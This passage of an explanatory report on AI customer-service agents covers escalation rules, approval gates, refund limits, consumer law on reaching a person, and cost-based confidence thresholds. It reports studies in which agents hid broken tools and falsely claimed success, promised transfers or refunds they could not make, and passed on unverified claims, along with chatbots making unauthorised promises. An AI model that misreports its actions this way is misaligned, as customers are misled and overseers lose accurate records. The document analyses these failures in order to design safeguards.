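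A missing tool makes the problem worse. If a customer asks for a person and the agent has no way to transfer anyone, it can still write that it is escalating the case, which is a common reply in support conversations. A direct test would remove the transfer tool and have simulated customers ask for a person. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a related experiment that made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files. Agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. An instruction to escalate difficult cases could therefore do harm if nobody has connected the transfer tool, because it makes the agent more likely to promise a transfer it can't make.

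### False answers that outlast the conversation

Suppose the agent tells Mei that her refund is on its way, although the return call failed, and she closes the chat. A model then writes a summary for the ticket, the company's record of her case: "Customer returned water bottle, refund issued." A week later Mei writes again because no money has arrived. At the start of the new conversation, the agent's input includes that summary but not the old error message.

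The false statement now looks like a company record. If the agent repeats it, the agent is no longer hallucinating in the strict sense, because the records support the statement. A grounding check, which looks for an approved source behind each claim in a reply, would pass the answer if it accepted ticket notes as a source. An employee who takes over the case would read the same note.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this happens in support tickets, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from cases where an agent based its next step on unverified text. In the running-total experiment, false answers that the researchers themselves had written into the history still caused new errors. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents that do part of a task)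 without verifying them. The travel-booking agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* created calendar events from reservation details that it had never observed.

Compressing a history can also lose true information. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants, checked whether models could still use earlier evidence after compression. GPT-5's performance barely changed, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's got worse.

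The safest remedy is probably to save tool results instead of what the agent said, and to label any claim that comes only from the agent. A note that the return call failed but the agent still promised a refund would alert the next reader at once.

### What a containment target rewards

A company could catch many of these errors by looking for them, but a team has less reason to look if its main target is the containment rate. If Mei gives up after the third useless reply, the system counts her conversation as contained. It would also count Fisk Bennett's as contained, as long as no employee got involved.

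The incentive is similar to the one Kalai and colleagues found in model tests, but stronger, because those tests give no points for a wrong answer. Containment gives a point to every conversation that ends without being passed to a person, so a convincing false answer scores as well as a true one, and an honest escalation scores nothing.

This score doesn't reach the model unless the company trains it on such data. The target influences the agent through the people who write the prompt, decide whether to connect a transfer tool and choose how prominently to offer it, even if they mean well. For example, a team might have 10,000 conversations a month, of which the agent contains 8,000 and solves 6,500. If a new prompt offers a person less often, containment might rise to 8,500 while the agent still solves only 6,500. The team's dashboard would show an improvement of five percentage points,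 although the extra 500 customers had given up.

There is still a good case for containment targets. Employees cost money, and a company that sends them every address change will have less to spend on difficult cases. Many customers would also prefer a correct answer now to a conversation with a person later. Employees make mistakes too. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day of the chatbot's answer, and the error still went uncorrected.

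Waiting time may be the strongest argument. Suppose one employee needs ten minutes per case on average, and both the arrivals and the lengths of cases vary at random. The standard formula for the average wait is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × 10 minutes

where ρ is the share of the employee's time that the cases fill. With four cases an hour, ρ is two thirds and customers wait 20 minutes on average. With five, they wait 50. One unnecessary escalation an hour thus adds half an hour to everyone's wait, including that of a customer whose bottle shattered and cut her hand. Larger teams have shorter waits, but theirs also rise steeply as the team approaches its capacity.

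So a company has good reason to use containment to measure how much work reaches its staff, but containment is a misleading measure of whether customers got help. The retrial rate is the share of customers who contact the company again about the same issue within a set period. It would reveal some of the 500 who gave up, but not those who went elsewhere or believed a false answer.

### Twelve turns at 98%

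Small error rates add up over a conversation. If an agent gets each turn right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets *t* turns in a row right with probability *p*^*t*. At 98% per turn, a 12-turn conversation is free of error with probability

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

so more than one conversation in five contains at least one error. To keep 95% of such conversations free of error, the agent would need to be right on about 99.6% of turns. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find how many turns a model can manage at a given success rate: ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *s* is that rate. With *s* at one half, an agent that is right 98% of the time manages about 34 turns and one that is right 99% of the time about 69. They use the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

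Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimate too pessimistic, because errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations, leaving more of the others error-free. Suppose that 90% of conversations are easy, with 99.5% of turns right, and 10% are hard, with 84.5% right. The average is still 98% per turn, but about 86% of all 12-turn conversations are error-free. Among the hard conversations, only 13% are error-free, far fewer than the average suggests.

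The estimate can also be too optimistic, because the error rate may rise during a conversation. If the 98% figure comes from a test of opening questions and the agent is right on only 95% of turns in the second half, about 65% of 12-turn conversations are free of error. Snowballing starts after the first error, so it adds errors to conversations that already have one but doesn't reduce the number that have none.

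Errors also repeat across conversations. An outdated help page can produce the same wrong answer for every customer who asks about that topic. An agent that is right on 98% of turns may therefore be wrong every time on a few topics and right on all the others. In such cases, correcting one page can remove hundreds of errors.

### Whether newer models correct themselves

Most of these experiments used older models, and newer ones may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. Reasoning removed the effect of past errors in Qwen3, and the loss from piecemeal requests has shrunk. Training can shrink it further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models specifically for such requests, mainly on maths problems, and recovered 75–100% of the loss, so the weakness is not inherent in language models. Without that training, the same models lost at least 31%.

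But a model that can recognise an error won't necessarily look for it. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims only when the researchers asked about them separately. Telling a model to check itself has worked poorly. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their previous total before each new sum, Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of space for their input and did worse. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

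Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent false action reports either. In Advani's simulations, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest share of failures that ended in a false claim of success. The models differed so much that a company should test the exact one it intends to use rather than rely on its release date or ability to reason.

Even a very good model needs evidence that contradicts its mistake in order to correct it. When the return tool reports an error, the agent has that evidence in its input, and better models should use it more often. If the only evidence is an outdated help page or a false ticket note, the agent may reason correctly and still repeat the mistake. A correction in a later reply also doesn't help a customer who has already closed the chat.

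## Deciding before launch what must go to a person

An agent may not notice its own mistakes, so a company should decide before launch which requests the agent may handle alone. It should list what customers ask for and what the agent's tools can change. It needs both lists because one tool can serve very different requests. For example, the tool that processes the return of Mei Davis's unwanted bottle might also accept one she had used for a year. The company should also decide which answers the agent may give alone, because Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's agent caused trouble without changing any record.

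### How to sort

Some requests have one right answer under a written rule, and others require discretion. To find out which kind a request is, a manager can have two employees separately decide the same twenty old cases of that kind. If they disagree on several, the rule doesn't settle the matter and a person should decide. A person should also handle any question on which two company texts contradict each other, until someone fixes the contradiction.

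Other requests have legal effects that the agent may miss. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives examples such as "I dispute this transaction" and "I need an accommodation". An agent can reply politely and accurately and still do harm if the message never reaches the department that has to act on it. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a customer's spoken notice of an error can start the bank's formal investigation. Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit, generally requires written notice to an address the lender has chosen, within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A chat message might therefore start the process under Regulation E but not count under Regulation Z, even though the customer believes she has done her part.

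An action with a legal effect doesn't always need a person. Cancelling a subscription ends a contract, but New York City began enforcing a "click-to-cancel" rule on 1 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). WilmerHale's law firm alert *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) says that cancelling must be as easy as signing up. A company that lets customers subscribe with one click but makes them queue for an employee to cancel may be breaking that rule.

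Some customers are less able than others to notice a mistake or recover from one, because they are ill, bereaved, in debt or unfamiliar with computers. A company seldom knows in advance who these customers are, but it can sort requests by subject. Requests about a death, an injury or unpaid debts often come from people in difficulty, so the company can send them to an employee without judging the individual customer. Age and disability matter too. BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), Spain's customer-service law, gives disabled customers and those aged 65 or over priority on phone lines.

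The company can often undo an action only for a limited time. It can correct a delivery address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and withdraw store credit until the customer spends it. For each tool, the team should write down who can reverse the action, until when, and what the customer would lose in the meantime.

The amount matters because a review costs money too. Suppose that a wrong refund is lost entirely. Reviewing refunds then pays for itself above

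*x* = *r* / (*e* × *d*)

where *r* is the cost of one review, *e* the share of refunds that the agent gets wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If a review costs $4, the agent is wrong in 4% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, *x* is $125. With an error rate of 1% it is $500. A company that hasn't yet measured its error rate should start with a low limit and raise it later.

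A limit on each refund is not enough, because ten refunds of $90 would all pass a $100 limit. The company also needs a limit per customer over, say, a month, and a daily limit for all customers combined. The daily limit guards against errors that repeat across customers, such as those from an outdated help page.

A limit on refunds also doesn't catch wrong refusals. If an agent wrongly tells Mei that she can't return her bottle, it makes no tool call, so an employee has nothing to approve. For larger sums, a refusal should go to a person too.

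The table applies these tests to an ordinary online retailer, using example amounts. "Approval needed" means the agent prepares an action and an employee approves or rejects it while the agent keeps talking to the customer. "Person only" means an employee takes over the conversation.

| Request | What matters most | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | The agent only reads the order record | Automatic |
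| "How long do I have to return this?" | A published rule answers it; if the agent finds none, it asks a person | Automatic |
| "Cancel my subscription" | The customer has a right to cancel and can subscribe again | Automatic |
| "Send it to a different address" | Reversible until dispatch, but useful to thieves | Automatic up to a limit: undispatched orders under $200 |
| "I want to return this bottle" | A written rule applies and the money goes back to the original payment method | Automatic up to a limit: $100 |
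| "Refund it to another card" | An exception to the rule, and hard to reverse if the request is a fraud | Approval needed |
| "Delete my account" | Nobody can restore it afterwards | Approval needed |
| "I never made this purchase" | Possible fraud, and a legal deadline may be running | Person only |
| "The bottle shattered and cut my hand" | Injury, possible liability, and danger to other customers | Person only |

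Mei's $54.04 return is below the limit, so the agent can handle it alone unless she has removed her credit card.

Some outside evidence supports treating disputed charges differently from returns. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* reports that New York City cited older research by the consultancy Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. These figures are second-hand and probably too low for a current agent, but a lower rate for billing disputes is plausible because they usually require someone to weigh conflicting accounts.

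### A rule for requests nobody foresaw

No list covers everything that customers ask, so the company also needs a general rule. A sensible version escalates if at least one of these conditions holds:

*c* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or its cost is above *L*

Here *c* is the estimated probability that the agent is right, *τ* is the escalation threshold and *L* is the spending limit. Choosing *τ* is a separate problem. The other two conditions come from the company's list of tools, so the software can check them without trusting the model.

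High confidence should not override the limit on cost, because models are often overconfident. If a company instead multiplied the chance of error by the cost and escalated only when the expected loss was high, a $5,000 refund at 99.9% confidence would go through, with an expected loss of $5. If the agent is actually right only 90% of the time, the expected loss is $500.

The rule is too strict if "irreversible" is taken literally, because almost every action is irreversible, even sending an email. The company should count an action as irreversible only if correcting it later would still leave the customer or the company with a real loss.

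It also doesn't cover cases like Mei's, where the card is missing. The agent may be completely certain that it has no permitted way to refund her, and there is no action whose cost or reversibility the software could check, so none of the three conditions applies. The company therefore needs a fourth condition, which is to escalate if no permitted action would solve the customer's problem.

### Limits in the instructions and limits in code

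A company can put a limit in the model's instructions ("never refund more than $100 without approval") or in the software that runs the tools. An instruction is quick to write and can cover situations that are hard to program, such as a customer who seems confused. But it fails when the model misapplies it, stops following it during a long conversation or makes an exception for a persistent customer. The failure may go unnoticed because the refund looks like any other in the log.

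If the refund tool's code rejects every amount above $100, nothing the customer writes can change that. But the code checks only what someone programmed it to check, so a limit on the amount still allows a $54.04 refund for the wrong item or a refund based on a false delivery record. The agent may also reach the same result with another tool, for example by issuing $150 in store credit when the limit covers only card refunds. And a fixed limit blocks some legitimate requests, which then need a way to reach an employee.

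Software that limits an agent's actions doesn't stop it from making promises. In the British case that Hinojosa describes, the shop's order system rejected the coupon code that the chatbot had generated for an 80% discount. The customer then paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments, and the owner still had to explain why the shop would not keep its chatbot's promise.

A rejected tool call should return an error, open a request for an employee, and give the agent an accurate sentence for the customer, such as "I can't approve this refund myself, so I have asked a colleague". Otherwise the agent has to explain the rejection in its own words, and it may instead say the request succeeded.

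An approval gate stops a tool from acting until a person approves. The agent calls the refund tool as usual, but the software stores the call and reports that it is waiting for approval. An employee sees the order, amount and destination along with the original records, because a summary written by the agent could contain the error she is supposed to catch. If she approves, the software checks that the order hasn't changed, then runs exactly the stored call. If nobody decides within a set time, the software alerts a supervisor.

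The weak point of a gate is the employee's attention. If the agent is right 96% of the time, she sees 24 correct requests for every wrong one and may start to approve them all without looking. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes a similar debate at an October 2026 hearing on Colorado's new law on automated decisions, where people asked whether a human review is meaningful because it is independent and careful or because it changes the outcome. Counting changed outcomes alone would be misleading, since a reviewer may rarely reject anything because the agent is very good. A gate on a few risky actions probably works better than one on everything, because the employee has more time for each case.

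### What model developers require

The companies that build the models set some rules that apply whatever instructions the deploying company writes. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. A business that deploys Claude may restrict it to certain subjects, but Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should not deceive them in ways that harm their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

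OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a chain of command. In its 2025 versions, not lying is a default that the deploying business can partly override, for instance by giving the assistant a different name and personality. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should also make clear which of its actions succeeded and which failed, so a false report of an action would violate it. Nor should the assistant deliberately do a poor job while pretending to help.

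These rules would help Mei if a retailer told its agent never to discuss refunds, because an agent that followed Anthropic's rule would tell her that it can't help with refunds, and she could phone the shop. But neither document requires the retailer to have someone answer. Both also describe how an agent should behave, and training doesn't guarantee that it will. So a company should test whether its agent admits that it can't help, especially if the company's instructions discourage the agent from mentioning employees.

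The developers' usage policies bind the deploying business more directly. Anthropic's policy requires companies to disclose that a consumer-facing chatbot is an AI, and to have a qualified professional review advice or decisions in high-risk fields such as law, health care and insurance. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas such as credit and employment without human review. An application for the retailer's credit card probably falls within these fields, but an ordinary refund does not.

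### Where the law stands

Some laws make a company liable for what its agent says or decides, and others give customers a right to reach a person.

| Rule | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, apparent authority, waiver and estoppel | False statements and unauthorised promises, in common-law countries | In force |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Significant decisions made solely by automated means, in the EU | In force |
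| Regulations E and Z | Errors in electronic payments and credit bills, in the US | In force |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | A person on request, normally within three minutes | In force since 28 December 2025; companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt |
| California's right to a human agent | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Adopted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
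| Colorado's act on automated decisions | Human review of consequential decisions | Adopted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's rule on automated customer service | Disclosure and a one-step transfer to a person | Proposed on 20 October 2026; still a proposal on 26 November |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Disclosure of AI and transfer to a person in the US | Proposed; introduced in the US Senate in July 2025 |
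| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 chatbot report | Problems with banks' chatbots | Never binding |

#### Liability for what the agent says

Moffatt won against Air Canada on the ground of misrepresentation, which compensates a customer for a loss she suffered by relying on a false statement. Under apparent authority, a court can hold a company to the promise itself, depending on what the company led customers to believe. Suppose an agent wrongly promises Mei $20 off her next order. If she hasn't bought anything yet, she has probably lost nothing and has no claim for misrepresentation, but she might get the discount under apparent authority.

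Two related arguments are waiver and estoppel. Waiver means the company voluntarily gives up a right, for example when the agent tells Mei to ignore a late-return fee. Estoppel prevents the company from going back on a statement after she has relied on it. According to Mondaq, these theories are separate, so a company that defeats one may still lose on another. Showing that the chatbot had no authority to change the contract, for instance, doesn't answer a claim that it misled the customer. The same analysis notes that the Air Canada decision does not bind US courts.

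Hinojosa supports apparent authority because the business chooses and monitors the agent, while the customer can't tell which promises the business has authorised. She answers the objection that liability will slow innovation by arguing that liability encourages companies to improve accuracy and keep meaningful human review. Her argument is strongest for ordinary promises about fees or refunds, and weaker for the 80% discount, which the customer had reason to doubt.

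She also thinks standard disclaimers should not protect a company. Mondaq is more cautious and treats a disclaimer as one fact among several. A warning that answers may contain errors counts for less if the agent greets customers by name inside their account and gives them a specific payment deadline. Customers rely less on a chatbot that gives opening hours on a public page. A company can use this distinction when it sorts its answers, and require a direct lookup for anything the agent says about a customer's own account.

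In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US federal agency for consumer finance, published a report on banks' chatbots that described inaccurate answers, failures to recognise disputes and poor access to human help. The report stated that it imposed no obligations and interpreted no law, so a company can't violate it. Its examples are still useful as test cases, because the underlying rules on payment and billing disputes do bind companies.

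#### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

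The article leaves large gaps for customer service. It covers only decisions, so it does not apply to a false answer about a return policy. A refused $54.04 refund is probably not significant enough to be covered, although closing a customer's account or cancelling their contract could be. The article also sets no time limit for reaching a person during a chat. Adding an employee to the process does not automatically take a decision outside the article. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, routinely approving the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement. The approval gate for account closures therefore needs a reviewer with the authority and time to refuse.

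#### Rights to reach a person

Spain's law is the most detailed. According to BOE, it bans answering machines and similar systems as the only form of customer service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point in the conversation. The company must ensure that "95%" of these requests reach a person within three minutes "on average", which leaves some doubt about how to measure compliance because it combines a percentage with an average. A customer who is unhappy with the employee can ask for a supervisor. If none is free within three minutes, the company may contact the customer later that working day.

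The law covers basic services such as energy, transport and post, whatever the provider's size, though banks and telecom companies mainly follow their own sector's rules. It covers other companies if they have at least 250 employees, annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law applies to foreign companies that sell to consumers in Spain, and companies must prove that they comply. They must give customers a code to track a complaint, so a company whose agent invented a case number would not have met this requirement.

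The preamble mentions a six-month adaptation period, but the binding provision gives companies twelve months. KPMG (2026) likewise puts the deadline at 28 December 2026.

California's rule allows more time. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that from 1 January 2027 a company must provide a person within 15 minutes of the request or schedule a conversation within one business day. A company without night staff can comply by scheduling the conversation, but its agent then needs a working appointment tool, or it may promise a call that nobody has scheduled.

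New York City's proposal would make three practices deceptive and unconscionable. The first is failing to tell customers promptly that they are dealing with an automated system. The second is advertising customer service but "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to useless menus or answering with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information" (quoted in Legal 500). The third is failing to offer a transfer to a person in a single step. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) explains that customers would not have to justify the request or go through more automated steps. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the company could offer another way to get help, such as a phone number, an email address or a message service with a stated response time.

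Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer commissioner, told reporters that companies had hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and block refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Under the city's proposal, a company could not blame its software for illegal conduct and would have to keep records of customer interactions for three years. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones within two years, and the company might also have to compensate customers.

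A separate city bill, the POWER Act, could matter more to a large company than those fines. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* says the bill could allow class actions for breaches of the chatbot rule, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear which companies the rule would cover. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that airlines and national banks are excluded because they fall under federal jurisdiction, but National Law Review describes the question as unresolved for banks. National Law Review gives the hearing date as 19 November, while Legal 500 gives 18 December.

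A right to speak to a person would have helped Fisk Bennett but not Cursor's customer, who saw no reason to ask for one. Customers can't ask for help with a mistake they haven't noticed, so even with such a right, the company still has to decide which requests go to a person.

### The objection about cost

Business groups expect these rules to raise costs. According to National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects that compliance costs may lead to higher prices, and that an employee who has to follow a script or lacks authority may not solve the problem anyway. Air Canada's handling of Moffatt supports the second objection, since an employee admitted the mistake but this did not lead to a refund.

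The burden also depends heavily on a company's size. If each case takes ten minutes, as in the earlier example of waiting times, an employee working alone can be busy only about 7% of the time, or roughly one case every two and a half hours, to answer 95% of requests within three minutes. A team of twenty could be busy about 75% of the time and still meet the target. Spain avoids the worst of this burden by exempting most smaller companies outside the basic services. In New York, the proposal's alternatives to an immediate transfer would have a similar effect, if the final rule keeps them.

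Supporters reply that customers already lose time and sometimes money when a chatbot blocks a refund or a cancellation, and that the company that chose the system should bear those losses. This is a good answer to the complaint about compliance costs, but not to Levitin's point about authority. To address that, a company has to let the employee who takes over correct a bill or approve a refund.

Infobae reports that Steven Fulop, head of the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone decides whether a chatbot has solved a problem. His question is a fair criticism of the ban on unresponsive or erroneous answers, which would require officials to judge the quality of conversations. It is a weaker criticism of the one-step transfer, because the customer decides whether she needs a person and an inspector only has to check that the button works.

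## Setting the confidence level below which the agent escalates

Under the rule for unforeseen requests, the agent escalates if the estimated probability that it is right is below the threshold *τ*. The best value of *τ* depends on what an employee's time costs and how much damage an error does, not on whether a figure such as 90% sounds careful. It is well below 90% for some questions and above 95% for others.

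### Deriving the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. If the agent escalates, the company pays a labour cost, c_l. If the agent acts and turns out to be wrong, the company pays a larger error cost, c_w. If it acts and is right, the company pays nothing. When the agent is right with probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × c_w on average, so the agent should escalate when

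c_l < (1 − *p*) × c_w

or, rearranged, when

*p* < 1 − c_l/c_w

The threshold *τ* is 1 minus the cost of a human contact divided by the cost of an error. Suppose an employee who costs €36 an hour needs ten minutes for a case, so a human contact costs €6. If telling a customer the wrong return period costs €24 on average, the threshold is 1 − 6/24, or 75%. At 75% confidence, the agent has a one in four chance of losing €24, so the expected loss is €6, the same as the cost of a human contact. If the error would cost €300, as when a refund goes to the wrong account, the threshold is 98%.

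The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio between what a right answer saves and what a wrong one costs, compared with escalating. Here those amounts are €6 and €18, the same one-to-three ratio as in Kalai and colleagues' penalty scheme for a 75% confidence threshold.

By 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow had worked out essentially the same threshold for machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Researchers now call this selective prediction, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. Selective prediction doesn't account for who handles the rejected cases. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a model together with the rule for passing cases to a particular expert, so the model can keep a hard case if the expert would do even worse. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju draw on both selective prediction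 and learning to defer.

Some systems set their confidence thresholds from a target error rate instead of costs. *LoMASA* (2026) describes one, a sales assistant for business customers that has a person as the last stage. This approach can mislead a manager who also cares about costs. If the threshold is 75%, lowering it adds only conversations in which the agent is less than 75% likely to be right, and each would cost more than it saves. The manager may still conclude that there is room to lower it, because the agent may be far more certain in most of the conversations it already keeps, so that only 3% of them contain an error.

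### What eight models did

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how models choose between acting and escalating. They turned records of human decisions into yes/no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, a lender would approve a loan or readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic. The model made a prediction, then decided whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included a clue with an accuracy figure, such as that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers could see how sure a model had to be before it acted.

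Researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and found the clue accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen3.5 family the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% against 56% for the smaller one, so size didn't predict caution. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, so by that line they would escalate more than half the time even with a clue that was always right. A company that replaces one model with another from the same developer may change how often its agent escalates, even if the prompt stays the same.

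None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the researchers hadn't yet told the models what an error cost. They then scored two models against a cost ratio of 4:1, for which the right threshold is 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy clue only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated as well | 63.9% | 75.8% |
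| More reasoning, no costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini made a mistake on a simple calculation about one time in eight. The figures are also rough, because the runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) helped more. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in every case except a borderline one, even on a film-rating task it hadn't trained on. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the sum correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50:1 that hardly matters, because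 escalating is right for any figure in that range. At 4:1 the model chose correctly in only 48–68% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

For a help desk, this suggests leaving the comparison to ordinary software, which needs no training to do it. The hard part is finding *p*. In these experiments it was given in the prompt, but a support agent isn't told that it has a 91% chance of being right about Mei's refund. The tasks also weren't customer conversations, and the eight models are small or no longer current. The results are good evidence that models differ in how readily they escalate, but little evidence of how often a support agent would choose correctly.

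### Overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose an agent is overconfident by 15 points. On a €24 question that it has a 65% chance of getting right, it estimates 80%, which is above the 75% threshold, so it acts. Acting costs 0.35 × €24, or €8.40 on average, when escalating would have cost €6. The overconfidence in effect lowers the agent's threshold to 60%. On a €300 question, the same agent acts whenever its actual chance of being right is at least 83%, and at 83% the average loss is €51.

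An underconfident agent wastes money too. If a wrong answer would cost €24 and the agent escalates a question it is 80% likely to get right, the company pays €6 to avoid an average loss of €4.80.

To measure overconfidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy clue and worked out which stated accuracy would have led to the same escalation rate. By this indirect measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual one of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. A support agent could likewise escalate too many questions about returns and too few about billing, so a company should check calibration separately for each topic.

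In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model wrote a software fix and another copy estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These were difficult programming tasks, so the gap is probably smaller for questions about return periods. Telling the second copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.

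If an agent's confidence is consistently too high or too low, a company can correct it using past conversations whose outcome it knows. For example, if the agent was right in 70% of the conversations where it reported 90% confidence, the software can treat every later "90%" as 70%. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a correction of this kind cut the average gap between GPT's confidence and its success rate from 42 points to one.

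Recalibration can't make the estimates better at separating working fixes from broken ones, though. Given one of each, GPT rated the working fix higher only 58% of the time. After recalibration, most fixes would get a confidence estimate near 35%, whether they worked or not, and an agent with a 75% threshold would escalate nearly everything.

An estimate can also rank conversations correctly and still be wrong as a probability. Suppose one agent rates three conversations at 99%, 97% and 95%, and another rates the same three at 80%, 60% and 40%. Both rank them identically, but with a threshold of 75% the first agent acts on all three and the second on only one. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that several common measures of confidence depend only on the order. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM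 Agents* (2026) found agents' stated confidence useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability. A ranking may be enough if a company has time to review exactly fifty conversations a day, but it needs real probabilities to apply the cost rule.

Training may make an agent's confidence figures more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task, and rewarded it for figures close to the actual outcome. In a text game about household chores, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to below 12. The model mainly learned to identify from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A support agent trained this way would predict that billing disputes tend to go badly, which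 the company could also learn from a table of past results. It would be less likely to detect that Mei's dispute had gone wrong.

The company can also skip the formula and test different cut-offs on old cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, counting reviewers' time at their hourly rate. The method works even with a badly calibrated score, as long as new conversations resemble the old ones.

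High thresholds are hard to check by any method. To be 95% sure that its agent handles one kind of request correctly at least 98% of the time, a company needs about 150 such conversations without an error. It may never collect that many for rare and expensive requests, which is another reason to keep the fixed spending limit.

### When the employee may be wrong too

The rule assumes that a person always gives the correct answer. This was true by definition in the experiments, because the correct answer was whatever a human had decided, but people at a help desk sometimes make mistakes.

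Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption. If the helper is right with probability *q*, escalating costs c_l + (1 − *q*) × c_w, and the threshold becomes

*q* − c_l/c_w

If the employee is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65% for the €24 question and from 98% to 88% for the €300 question. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should therefore handle the €300 question itself, since the employee would be wrong just as often and cost €6 more. Shaikh, an independent researcher, wrote the formula for a small model that passes work to a larger one, but the same arithmetic applies when the work goes to a person.

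Applying it is harder because *q* depends on the case. Shaikh's basic model assumes that the helper's reliability doesn't depend on what the first agent found difficult. An employee with the right authority can refund Mei at once when her card is missing, but may also be guessing when two company texts contradict each other. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore argues that a company with limited reviewing time should rank cases by both their risk and whether a reviewer can do anything about them. On its benchmark, this ranking and one based on risk alone nearly tied on one measure of how many wrong answers got through, so considering what a reviewer can do may matter less than estimating risk accurately.

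### Looking something up first

An agent in doubt often has a cheaper option than escalating. Suppose it is 70% sure that Mei's refund can go through. Acting would cost €7.20 on average and escalating costs €6, so under the rule it should escalate. But it could first read her profile, which costs almost nothing. If there is a two-thirds chance that the profile shows a valid card, which raises *p* to 95%, and a one-third chance that the card is missing, which lowers *p* to 20%, the agent would act in the first case, at an average cost of €1.20, and escalate for €6 in the second. Checking first therefore costs €2.80 on average, less than half the cost of escalating immediately.

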